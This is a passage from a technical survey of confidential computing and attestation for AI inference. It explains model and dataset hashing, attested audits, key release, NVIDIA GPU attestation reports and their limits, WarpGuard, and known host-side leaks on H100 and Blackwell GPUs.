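Chantasantitam and colleagues define evidence for evaluating a model and for modifying it. For an evaluation, the evidence contains hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test set and the score. For quantization or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), it contains hashes of the model before and after, the settings, and any additional data. A verifier can link attestations through the hashes they share. For example, if one attestation shows that model B is a quantized copy of model A, and another shows B's score on a test, the hash of B connects the two. A third attestation could connect B to a particular answer.

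Datasets cause a difficulty here, because many are too large for memory and training programs read their records in random order. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the hashes of the records instead:

dataset hash = h(record 1 ‖ 1) × h(record 2 ‖ 2) × … modulo a large prime

If three records had the hashes 5, 7 and 11 and the prime were 97, the product would be 385, which leaves a remainder of 94 when divided by 97. The remainder is the same whatever order the hashes are multiplied in. Each hash includes the record's position in the dataset, so a dishonest host can't swap records unnoticed.

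This adds roughly 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, which matters little when the operation is slow. Fine-tuning the Llama model with the dataset on disk took 1.4% longer, and quantizing it, which needed no dataset, took 5% longer. Running MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, took 2.6% longer with the questions in memory and about 13% longer with them on disk. But computing simple statistics over a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332. They also confirmed the properties they wanted from the protocol using Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on message exchanges. Their Tamarin model treats the VM and GPU as one trusted unit, so it doesn't cover attacks that switch the GPU, and they exclude physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing, for example).

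*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system for auditing a model without revealing the weights to the auditor or the test questions to the developer, who could otherwise train on them. Both parties check the attestation of a newly started TEE, then send it their material encrypted. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and publishes an attestation in a public log, tying the hashes of the model, test code and test data to the score. When the model later goes into service, another TEE fetches this record and stops if the hash of the loaded model differs. Each answer then comes with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the response and the audit result.

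The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU, and used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model quantized to 4 bits. These are the costs and speeds they measured:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| TEE on CPU | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of CPU cores, no TEE | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no TEE | $0.12 | 202 |

The TEE therefore cost 2.2 times as much as an unprotected CPU and about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times for the GPU comparison, but that is the ratio for the unprotected CPU.) Most of the cost comes from running a language model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a GPU with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times.

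Their design can also quantize a model inside a TEE and attest that the small version came from the large one. They suggest that a provider could audit the small version and serve the large one. This seems too generous, because attesting the conversion proves where the small model came from but doesn't prove that it behaves like the large one. In their tests, the quantized model scored 51.4% on MMLU in the TEE and the higher-precision model scored 58.9% on the GPU, though the two runs also differed in context size. A user should check that the audited model's digest matches that of the model now in service.

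### Encrypting the weights

With attested key release, the encrypted weights can be kept in ordinary cloud storage, because they can't be read without the key. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, a reference design for confidential inference, requires every component that handles unencrypted weights, prompts or intermediate results to be inside the attested boundary.

The key service must identify the exact program requesting the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the example of a company that licenses an expensive model to a customer who runs it on their own infrastructure. Confidential AI protects a whole Kubernetes machine as one confidential VM, and containers start on it later, so two different programs on that machine have the same launch measurement. If the key service checked only this measurement, the customer could start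 their own container on an approved machine and collect the key. Confidential AI therefore added a separate identity for each workload, and the service releases the key only to the approved container image started with the approved arguments.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient and often already supports attestation. But an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the release policy and grant themselves access regardless of attestation. If the owner runs a key service on their own machine, the cloud account no longer controls the policy, but the owner has to secure the network connection and write the code that checks attestation reports, which is easy to get wrong. The key service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's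 two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this, but it is difficult to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

The approved program can still leak the weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes application flaws from the threats its design covers. The design also doesn't prevent the infrastructure's operator from shutting the service down.

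Key release shows the user only that an approved machine was able to decrypt a certain model. If the approved software can also load other models, the machine could receive the key and still answer using a different one. Common forms of disk encryption also don't detect changes to the data they hide. Modelwrap's encrypted format adds this check by having the VM decrypt the disk and then compare its contents against the root hash. The weights stay hidden from Tinfoil if the customer gives the key only to the attested VM.

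### What a matching digest leaves open

The same weights can give quite different answers depending on how the server uses them. Quantization is the most awkward case because it is what many users suspect. dm-verity checks the data read from disk, but an inference server can read the original 16-bit weights and convert them to 8 bits while loading, and the digest will still match. To rule this out, the verifier needs to know the server's code and settings.

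Tinfoil's configuration file helps with this because it contains the command that starts the inference server, and the model location in that command includes the root hash. Anyone who reads the file would also see a fixed context limit (the maximum amount of text the model can take into account) or a quantization setting in the command. The model name that the API displays is only another argument in the command, so users should rely on the root hash rather than the name.

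An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original files, so a digest of the base model stays the same when somebody adds one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* includes the adapter in its model measurement for its own application, along with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions that precede the user's text. Sampling settings, such as the temperature that controls the randomness of the answers, are easy to overlook. The evidence that Chantasantitam and colleagues define for a single answer doesn't list them, so a verifier would have to find them in the measured code or ask for an additional hash.

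*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes measuring the model together with the scoring criteria, prompt template and software when a funding agency uses a language model to help assess applications. The agency publishes a signed list of approved hashes for all four in advance. An auditor can later confirm that a particular assessment used the approved versions, without the agency revealing the criteria to applicants. Bicakci hasn't tested the design on a working system. Bicakci notes that the agency has a conflict of interest if it also maintains the list, and would prefer an independent body to do so. The evidence can't show that the criteria are fair or that the model applies them well.

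When a model's weights are secret, a matching digest shows only that they haven't changed, and a user who sees a new digest can't tell whether the new model is an improvement or a cheaper substitute. With an audit like the one Schnabl and colleagues describe, the user also knows that the weights with that digest achieved a certain score, but the provider has to repeat the audit after every update.

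*Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer attested inference through their model APIs, although Google and Amazon sell the underlying protected machines as cloud services. It estimates that providers could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years by adapting this infrastructure.

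## What does a GPU's attestation report prove?

An NVIDIA GPU's attestation report proves that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running firmware signed by NVIDIA, with security settings that match values NVIDIA has published. It contains nothing about the model, the inference server or the answers, so evidence about those has to come from the confidential VM.

NVIDIA publishes overviews of this system but keeps most of the firmware closed. When a developer asked on its forum what two of the hardware components do (*About CE and SEC2*), the company replied that these were internal names it did not document further. The fullest public account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), which covers the H100, a GPU of NVIDIA's Hopper generation. The researchers modified the open-source parts of the driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, intercepted calls to the closed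 parts, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents, so some of their account is inference.

### Three controllers and their boot order

A Hopper GPU has three small processors that handle security, separate from the cores that do the arithmetic:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from read-only code inside the chip and checks the firmware that starts next.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) initializes and manages the GPU. It also agrees on encryption keys with the driver in the confidential VM.
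- SEC2, the Secure Processor, verifies and decrypts commands and data from the confidential VM, and erases GPU memory that is no longer needed.

An NVIDIA engineer gave the boot order in a forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* On boards with a separate security chip, that chip starts first and checks the FSP's firmware, which the FSP's own read-only code also checks. The FSP starts next, then the GSP, then SEC2.

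Gu and colleagues reconstructed the GSP's start in more detail:

1. The driver in the confidential VM puts two firmware images in unprotected memory. It sends the FSP the address of the first image, along with its hash and signature.
2. The FSP copies this image and verifies NVIDIA's signature on it. If the signature is valid, the image can run.
3. The first image copies the second into the GPU's memory and verifies it too.
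4. The GSP starts running the second image and begins negotiating keys with the driver.

Secure boot stops the GPU from running firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed. The GPU also measures what it starts, and the measurements go into the attestation report. Secure boot alone wouldn't show a remote customer which signed firmware had started.

Sources disagree about which controller performs the attestation. According to Gu and colleagues, an NVIDIA engineer and a Microsoft researcher said in a conference talk that the FSP does, but NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing it. The engineer on the forum said that a section of the GSP's firmware signs the message. Gu and colleagues think the choice between the FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. That seems right for customers, who have to trust all of this firmware anyway, but a researcher looking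 for flaws in the signing code needs to know which firmware to examine.

The division of work is also changing. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes starting it through the FSP on both generations, without SEC2, so the SEC2 route is probably an alternative and not a replacement. Either way, the change would make little difference to a customer, because checking a single Blackwell GPU takes the same steps and gives the same kind of result as checking a Hopper one, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

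### From the fused key to the signature

During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into each GPU. At boot, the GPU combines this key with measurements of certain firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. It signs attestation reports with the private half, and the device identity key signs the certificate for the public half. If that firmware changes, the GPU derives a different attestation key, so the attestation key is evidence about the firmware.

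A verifier needs five certificates to trace the signature back to NVIDIA:

| Certificate | What it identifies | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's certificate authority | The verifier's own copy |
| Model | The model of GPU | The driver |
| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual GPUs | The driver |
| Device identity | The key fused into this GPU | The GPU |
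| Attestation | The key derived for this GPU and its firmware | The GPU |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it. Otherwise, a compromised driver could supply a false root and a complete chain of false certificates beneath it, and every signature would pass verification.

The verifier then checks with an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. If someone extracts a GPU's key, signatures made with it remain mathematically valid, so verifiers will reject them only after NVIDIA learns of the theft and revokes the key's certificate.

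### 64 records and NVIDIA's reference values

After these checks, the verifier obtains the report and verifies its signature. The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some component or setting, and a block of information that identifies the firmware and driver versions. In their slides for a 2023 talk, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, describe several groups of measurements:

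| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Settings fixed in manufacturing | Fuses that control debugging, firmware revocation and confidential computing |
| Firmware stored on the card, called the VBIOS | Signatures of the firmware loaded from it, and tables used to initialize the device |
| Firmware from the driver package | Signatures of the code for the GPU's security controllers |
| Settings made while starting | Firewalls and the state of the debugging interfaces |
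| Settings made while running | Whether the GPU is in production or development mode, and how it separates protected environments |

Some of these measurements can change after boot, and software in the VM can request a new report at any time. A GPU report can therefore reveal some later changes to the GPU's settings, whereas a confidential VM's launch measurement stays fixed.

NVIDIA publishes the reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests. Each VBIOS release and each driver release has its own manifest, because NVIDIA updates the two separately. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives the example file name NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, in which GH100 is the Hopper chip and 535.104.05 is the driver version. The verifier reads the version identifiers from the report, downloads the matching files, checks their signatures, and compares each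 measurement with the values the files allow.

The verifier uses the GPU's own version identifiers to choose which files to download, so a match doesn't show that the firmware is up to date. A GPU running a two-year-old release would pass the comparison unless NVIDIA had revoked the reference values for that release. A customer worried about a flaw that NVIDIA has since fixed needs a separate rule that sets a minimum version.

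A mismatch can occur without an attack. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by programming fuses, so that the card stays usable. According to an NVIDIA advisory, this repair changes the measurements, and drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognize the change as legitimate, so attestation fails. Such a failure is hard for an outsider to diagnose because the reference files give the records generic names such as Measurement_1 and don't identify the component each one describes.

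### Reading a verifier's result

NVIDIA offers two tools that spare customers from comparing the 64 hashes themselves. One is a verifier program that runs inside the confidential VM, and the other is a cloud service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, that does the same check and signs the result. A remote user should trust the verifier program's result only if the VM's own measurements cover that program. Using the cloud service means trusting NVIDIA to do the comparison, which adds little to the trust the user already places in NVIDIA for making the chip, certifying its key and publishing the reference values.

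The result comes as one overall token, which is a small signed document, and one token for each device (NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its claims explains the format). The statements in a token are called claims. A shortened sample in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its command-line tool contains the device type "gpu", the claim `secboot` set to true, driver version 575.32, and the message "Ok". A full result contains many more claims, and the table covers the important ones in version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, without the prefixes `x-nvidia-` and `x-nvidia-gpu-`.

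| Claim | Value in a good result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| `attestation-report-nonce-match` | true | The GPU produced this report for this check, so it isn't an old recording |
| `attestation-report-cert-chain` | valid, with revocation status "good" | NVIDIA certified the signing key and hasn't revoked it |
| `attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match` | true | The firmware identifier in the key's certificate agrees with the report |
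| `attestation-report-signature-verified` | true | Nobody has altered the report since the GPU signed it |
| `driver-rim-signature-verified`, `vbios-rim-signature-verified` | true | The reference values are authentic |
| `driver-rim-version-match`, `vbios-rim-version-match` | true | The reference values are for the versions that the GPU reported |
| `measres` | success | The measurements match the reference values |
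| `secboot` | true | Secure boot is on |
| `dbgstat` | disabled | The GPU's debugging facilities are off |
| `hwmodel`, `ueid` | text | The GPU's hardware model and its identifier |
| `driver-version`, `vbios-version` | text | Which releases the GPU reported |
| `overall-att-result` | true | The verification as a whole succeeded |

Most of these claims are about whether the evidence is authentic. Only `measres`, `secboot` and `dbgstat` describe the GPU's condition, and `measres` summarizes all the measurements in one word.

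The verifier's result has no separate claim for confidential-computing mode, in which the GPU blocks the host from its memory and encrypts its traffic with the confidential VM. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud state that the signed report records whether this mode is on, off or in a developer setting that turns the protections off for performance testing. They also describe the comparison with reference values as a test of whether the GPU is configured correctly for confidential computing. A user who reads only the verifier's result therefore has to infer the mode from `measres`.

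A user can add requirements to the standard checks by writing a policy. An example policy from NVIDIA tests the device type, secure boot and debugging status. It would also be sensible to require a minimum version, for the reason given above.

After a successful check, the user can have software in the confidential VM switch the GPU to a "ready" state, in which it accepts work. A working GPU therefore doesn't show a remote user that anybody checked it, unless the VM's measured software requires the check.

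### Why the "driver" measurement leaves out the driver

The claims mention the driver so often that a reader could easily think the GPU attests it. A developer who had compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver was surprised to find that the check still passed, and asked about it on NVIDIA's forum under the title *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

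NVIDIA's driver package contains a kernel driver, which runs on the CPU inside the confidential VM's operating system, and firmware for the GPU's controllers, which the kernel driver loads onto the GPU at startup. The "driver" measurement is the GPU's measurement of the firmware it receives. According to the reply on the forum, NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly. The table of measurements in the slides by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud is consistent with this, since it lists only the code that the GPU loads from the driver package.

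The GPU can't easily verify the kernel driver, because it can't inspect the CPU's memory to see what the driver contains. If the driver sent a hash of itself, a modified driver could send the original's hash instead. The `driver-version` claim has the same limitation. It identifies the release that the GPU reported, and the developer's altered driver could load the genuine firmware from that release.

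The driver negotiates the keys for the encrypted link with the GPU, so a modified driver could leak those keys or copy prompts before encrypting them. The confidential VM's report therefore has to cover the driver, for example through a measured, read-only root file system that contains it. The developer on the forum came to the same conclusion. Many deployments attest only the processor and the virtual firmware, which leaves this gap open even when the GPU passes every check.

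### What the GPU's report leaves out

Another user asked on NVIDIA's developer forum whether the report could also identify the process, container or model on the GPU at a given time. NVIDIA's documentation defines 31 claims about each GPU in version 3.0, and none of them does this:

- There is no model digest. To the GPU, weights are data that arrive after it has started.
- There is no measurement of the inference server or the process using the GPU. Both run on the CPU.
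- There is no measurement of the programs that the GPU executes. An inference server sends these to the GPU while it runs, to multiply matrices for instance.
- There is no hash of a prompt or an answer.

A GPU's attestation report does not show which model is loaded. A provider could load a 70-billion-parameter model in the morning and an 8-billion-parameter one in the afternoon on the same GPU, and the measurements could match NVIDIA's reference values both times.

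Using the model digest as the nonce wouldn't help much, because the GPU would sign it without checking that it matches anything in the GPU's memory. The digest would be no stronger as evidence than one in the guest-supplied field of a CPU report.

The GPU's report is still necessary, because without it a measured inference server could be sending the weights and prompts to a modified or imitation GPU that leaks them. Intel's design for attesting a TDX machine together with an NVIDIA GPU uses two independent verifiers, Intel's service and NVIDIA's. Even with both reports, a dishonest operator might supply a GPU report from a GPU in another machine.

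### Attesting what the GPU executed

All these measurements describe the GPU's firmware and settings, but a program can misbehave on a correctly configured GPU. In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at NVIDIA, try to provide evidence about the program's execution. Their example is a robot whose CPU chooses an AI model and runs it on a GPU, while a separate safety monitor checks the execution and can stop the robot.

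The technique, control-flow attestation, already exists for CPUs. Before deployment, the verifier maps the program's blocks of instructions and the permitted jumps between them. A trusted component records the path the program takes as it runs, and the verifier compares that path with the map. This can reveal an attack that leaves the program's file unchanged. For example, an attacker might send an oversized input that overwrites a function's return address, so that the program continues somewhere else.

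This is harder on GPUs because they run thousands of threads at once, and recording each one would produce too much data. WarpGuard reduces the amount of recording by using the way NVIDIA GPUs execute threads in groups of 32, called warps. As long as the threads in a warp follow the same path, one thread records it for all 32. If they split up at a branch, the GPU runs each subgroup in turn, and one thread in each subgroup records its path.

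The CPU's side matters too, because the CPU decides which program the GPU runs. Each time it launches one, WarpGuard records a hash of the GPU program, the number of threads, and the place in the CPU program where the launch occurred. The verifier has a list of what each of these places may launch. Together, the records are meant to expose five kinds of attack:

| Attack | What would expose it |
|---|---|
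| Hijacking the CPU program | A jump that isn't on the CPU program's map |
| Hijacking a GPU program | A jump that isn't on the GPU program's map |
| Altering a GPU program before launch | A hash that matches no approved program |
| Launching the wrong approved program | A hash that isn't on the list for that place in the CPU program |
| Changing the number of threads | Launch settings that aren't on the list |

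Lindenmeier and colleagues built a prototype on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices, and reproduced a known attack on a GPU program. An oversized index overwrote a return address, and execution jumped into a function that added 10 to a number instead of 1. WarpGuard detected the jump immediately because it was not on the map, even though the function belonged to the approved program and its blocks were on the map.

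The paper tests only this attack in practice. For altered programs, wrong programs and changed thread counts, it argues that the design would work. The prototype collects the CPU's path but doesn't verify it, and a person has to compare the launch records with the permitted launches by hand.

One of those arguments looks weak for the prototype. The paper says the hash covers every byte of a GPU program's instructions, so any change would alter it. But the implementation it describes hashes only each instruction's position and operation code. An attacker who changed a number inside an instruction, but not its operation, might therefore go undetected. The hash function, FNV-1a, is also a fast hash that was not designed to resist deliberate forgery. A stronger hash over the complete instructions would fix both problems.

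The prototype is also slow. On eight AI programs for tasks such as recognizing objects in images, recording every block reduced throughput by a factor of 15.5 to 120. Recording only the start of each function reduced it by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, but this misses attacks that stay within a function. ResNet-50, an image classifier, processed 20.5 queries per second with every block recorded and 82.1 with only function starts recorded. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code, so hardware support might reduce it considerably. Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overhead moderate, which is fair for a robot that needs a few dozen answers per second. For a large language model, even a 1.9-fold slowdown would nearly double the number of GPUs needed.

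WarpGuard also assumes that the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's runtime software are trustworthy. A customer who distrusts the provider can't assume this, so an AI service would first need a confidential VM's report that covers all three. The GPU keeps its records in memory that a hijacked GPU program could overwrite before the CPU collects them. The design also can't yet handle GPU programs that AI frameworks such as PyTorch generate while running, because nobody can map them in advance.

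Even a finished version would provide little evidence of which model was running, because it checks the path through a program and not the data the program works on. Two models with the same architecture but different weights can run the same GPU programs with the same number of threads, so all the records could look normal even if a provider replaced a model with a fine-tuned copy.

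## Does attestation show that weights and prompts are protected in memory?

CPU and GPU attestation reports can show that a server's memory protections were on, but those protections don't encrypt the data everywhere. NVIDIA's H100 keeps weights and prompts unencrypted in its own memory and relies on a hardware barrier to block the host's access. A valid report also doesn't rule out small leaks in NVIDIA's design, such as message headers that the host can read.

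### The path of one prompt

Suppose a customer has encrypted a prompt to a key that only the confidential VM holds, and the VM uses a single H100. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how data travels between the CPU and the GPU. The whole journey runs like this:

1. The VM decrypts the prompt in its private memory, which the CPU keeps encrypted.
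2. The inference server turns the text into tokens. NVIDIA's software in the VM encrypts them with a key it shares with the GPU and copies the result into a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the host and the GPU can read. NVIDIA calls this a bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the encrypted tokens over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices. It checks them for tampering and decrypts them into the GPU's protected region.
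4. The GPU computes the answer from plaintext tokens and plaintext weights.
5. A copy engine encrypts the answer and writes it to the staging buffer. The VM decrypts it in private memory and sends it to the customer over an encrypted connection.

The weights take the same route into the GPU when the server loads the model, and then stay there.

| Location | Encrypted? | Other protection | Evidence |
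|---|---|---|---|
| The VM's private memory | Yes | The CPU refuses access by the host | CPU report, including the debug flag |
| Staging buffer and PCIe link | Yes | None, so the host can copy or overwrite the encrypted data | GPU report for the mode and firmware; CPU report for the driver, if the measurements cover it |
| Protected region of an H100 | No | A hardware barrier refuses access by the host | GPU report, which covers the mode, firewalls and debugging |

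### The CPU's debug and policy flags

A confidential VM can start in a debug mode that lets the host read the VM's memory in decrypted form through the processor's debugging functions. Developers need this to find faults, but it removes the protection a customer wants. On SEV-SNP and TDX, the launch measurement is the same whether debugging is on or off, so a verifier that checks only the measurement could accept a VM whose memory the host can read.

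The debug flag is in a separate field of the report. On TDX it is bit 0 of ATTRIBUTES, as a Linux kernel patch by Shutemov shows, and on SEV-SNP it is bit 19 of POLICY. According to Intel, debugging and performance monitoring can be allowed on a TDX machine only when it is created, and its attestation report includes both settings. A host therefore can't turn debugging on after a customer has checked the report.

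In AMD's original SEV, a hypervisor that changed the policy flags also made the measurement invalid, according to the documentation for QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. Verifiers for SEV-SNP and TDX, by contrast, need an explicit rule that rejects debug mode.

Even with debugging off, the CPU protects only part of the VM's memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* distinguishes private memory, which gets full protection, from shared memory, which the hypervisor can read. The guest marks memory as private or shared with a bit in its page tables, which map a program's memory addresses to physical ones. The guest needs shared memory for the staging buffer, among other things. If a faulty kernel put a plaintext prompt in shared memory, no field in the report would show it, so the customer has to rely on the measured software to use shared memory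 correctly.

### Encryption between the CPU and the GPU

When the GPU starts, it and the driver in the VM agree on a master secret, from which both then derive a set of keys. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys on an H100, 32 of which belong to the copy engines. Each of the eight logical copy engines has four keys, because ordinary programs and the operating system each use a separate key for each direction of transfer.

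The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect any change. Each end also keeps its own message counter, which is an input to the encryption. If the host records a message and resends it, the check fails because the receiver's counter has advanced.

The counter has a limited range, so a busy server must eventually replace its keys. NVIDIA's release notes for its August 2025 software (NVIDIA, 2025) list no support for replacing them on a running Blackwell GPU or on Hopper GPUs in a multi-GPU mode called Protected PCIe. In Protected PCIe mode, users had to restart the VM to get new keys, and an application would crash if the counter ran out. NVIDIA also warns that an attacker could record the encrypted traffic and try to break it. The risk is small for most customers, but a successful attestation doesn't rule it out.

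### Plaintext behind a hardware barrier

The H100's main memory sits in the same package as the GPU chip. NVIDIA considers this memory secure against everyday physical attack tools and doesn't encrypt it, so the GPU can compute at full speed. NVIDIA doesn't promise to prevent more sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the memory.

The barrier blocks the host from the protected region and from most of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings. It also restricts the GPU's own computing units. Once a unit has accessed the protected region, it can't access any memory outside it, so a faulty program can't use it to copy a prompt to where the host could read it. The copy engines can write outside the region, but they encrypt the data first. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU also disables a common hardware debugging port and gives the server's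 remote-management controller only basic information about the card's health.

A customer should assume that a B200 GPU holds weights and prompts as plaintext in its memory, as the H100 does, unless NVIDIA documents otherwise. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data as encrypted in GPU memory on a server with B200s, but it tests only performance. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes mention encrypted memory traffic for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell product with external memory chips, but not for the B200.

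The host can turn the GPU's confidential-computing mode on or off. Gu and colleagues explain that a change to this setting takes effect only after the GPU resets, and that the reset erases the session keys and the GPU's memory before the host can read that memory. A host therefore shouldn't be able to read a running model's data by turning the mode off.

NVIDIA gives conflicting descriptions of CC-DevTools, the GPU's developer mode. Its introduction to the H100's confidential mode says developer mode disables the security protections, while Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encryption stays on and only the performance counters become accessible. Either way, a customer shouldn't send a prompt to a GPU in this mode, and NVIDIA states that attestation will fail. But the GPU enters its "ready" state automatically in developer mode, so it accepts work even if nobody has checked its attestation.

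### Scanning the H100's registers

Gu and colleagues tested how much of the GPU a malicious host can still see. Their server had two AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100 GPUs. The software available to them couldn't protect several GPUs together, so they gave one GPU to a confidential VM with 64 GB of memory. They used two VM configurations, with driver versions 550.54.15 and 570.86.15.

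In one experiment, they read the entire 16 MB address range through which the host reaches the GPU's control registers, in steps of four bytes. This took 4,194,304 reads in each mode:

| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | about 12% | 99.78% |

About 333,000 fields returned values in normal mode, so the barrier hides nearly all of them. The 1,042 it doesn't hide are hard to judge because NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of them do. Some are probably harmless, since the host still needs to manage the card. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what these registers do and why the host needs them.

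A zero in this test can mean either that the barrier hid a register or that no register exists at that address. The program only read the registers, so the test doesn't show which ones a host could change.

### Six routes between the VM and the GPU

The same researchers examined the traffic that crosses the staging buffers. They found six routes, each with its own protection:

| Route | What it carries | What a malicious host could see or change |
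|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor (GSP) | Management requests from the driver | Read the headers; possibly reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers with the GSP | Small blocks of data from the driver | Estimate the size of a transfer from its duration |
| Memory faults | Records of failed memory accesses | See a pointer move when a fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Tasks that manage memory shared by the CPU and GPU | Read or change some queue pointers and completion signals |
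| Memory erasure | Commands to wipe freed memory | Read the commands and change the completion signals |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs | Weights, prompts and GPU programs | Unknown |

The clearest leak was in the commands to the GSP. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves its header readable. The researchers confirmed this by reading the memory from the hypervisor.

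A host could find these headers without knowing their location in advance. The driver keeps a table of 129 addresses for the command queues, and the first entry is the address of the table itself. The host can therefore search for the table by checking whether each 4,096-byte page starts with its own address. It can then follow the table to the headers, where one field can sometimes be used to identify the type of command with high accuracy.

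The host might also change the pointers that determine which command comes next. Gu and colleagues argue that this could make the GPU repeat or skip commands, but they don't demonstrate such an attack. They recommend encrypting the headers as well.

The timing leak is weaker. The researchers recorded all 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP during one VM's lifetime. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time whatever their size, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host could use the difference to tell large transfers from small ones, but not to read the data.

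SEC2, which erases the memory, can't encrypt messages, so its signal that an erasure is complete is unprotected. The erasure commands are signed, so a host can't alter them, but it might falsely signal that the GPU has finished. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team.

CUDA is the most important route for a customer because it carries the weights and prompts. Gu and colleagues couldn't check it fully because NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code. But they saw CUDA's driver fetch keys for the copy engines and call standard encryption functions, which fits NVIDIA's description. They call their account of how CUDA protects each kind of data "reasoned speculation".

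Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 GiB of data from a B200 to the VM and counted 17,505 calls to the decryption function, which processed 8.44 GiB in total. This is good evidence that large transfers from the GPU are encrypted. The test didn't cover transfers to the GPU, and it doesn't rule out leaks of smaller items, such as the settings for starting a GPU program.

An attestation report can't reveal these leaks, because they occur on a genuine GPU with approved firmware and the correct settings. The flaws Gu and colleagues confirmed expose information about the GPU's activity, but the researchers didn't recover any weights or prompts.

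### Models that need several GPUs

Large models often don't fit on one GPU, so the server divides them among several. The GPUs then exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Whether this traffic is encrypted depends on the GPU's generation and mode.

| Mode | GPUs in one confidential VM | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | No such traffic |
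| Protected PCIe on Hopper | 8, with 4 switches | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Multi-GPU on Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Protected PCIe does not encrypt NVLink traffic between the GPUs, because NVIDIA left that encryption out to improve performance. Someone who could tap the links or switches might read or alter intermediate results computed from a customer's prompt. This would probably require physical access to the server, because the VM controls all eight GPUs and all four switches.

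The attestation for this mode measures the switches as well as the GPUs. A successful check is therefore evidence that the switches are configured as expected, but the links between them and the GPUs are still unencrypted. A customer worried about physical access needs to know which mode the provider uses, as well as whether attestation succeeded.

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink traffic, according to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Nertney and Mandakolathur described the feature in August 2025, but NVIDIA's software release that month supported only one B200 per confidential VM. A user in the thread later reported that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590.

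In 2026, NVIDIA lists the HGX B200 and HGX B300 as supporting up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. Hopper remains in use, and the *Release Notes* for NVIDIA's confidential-container design include the H100 and H200 in both single-GPU and Protected PCIe modes. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* adds the newer Rubin generation and advertises rack-wide protection with the Vera Rubin NVL72.

A standard called TDISP may eventually make the staging buffer unnecessary. It lets a verified GPU access the VM's private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. This would remove much of the software that decides what to encrypt. The CPU, GPU, firmware and drivers must all support it. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used only staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, although Linux gained initial support for the link encryption in February 2026. In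 June, Asad and Grunseid also reported that the necessary support was not yet available on their system.

### What the protection costs

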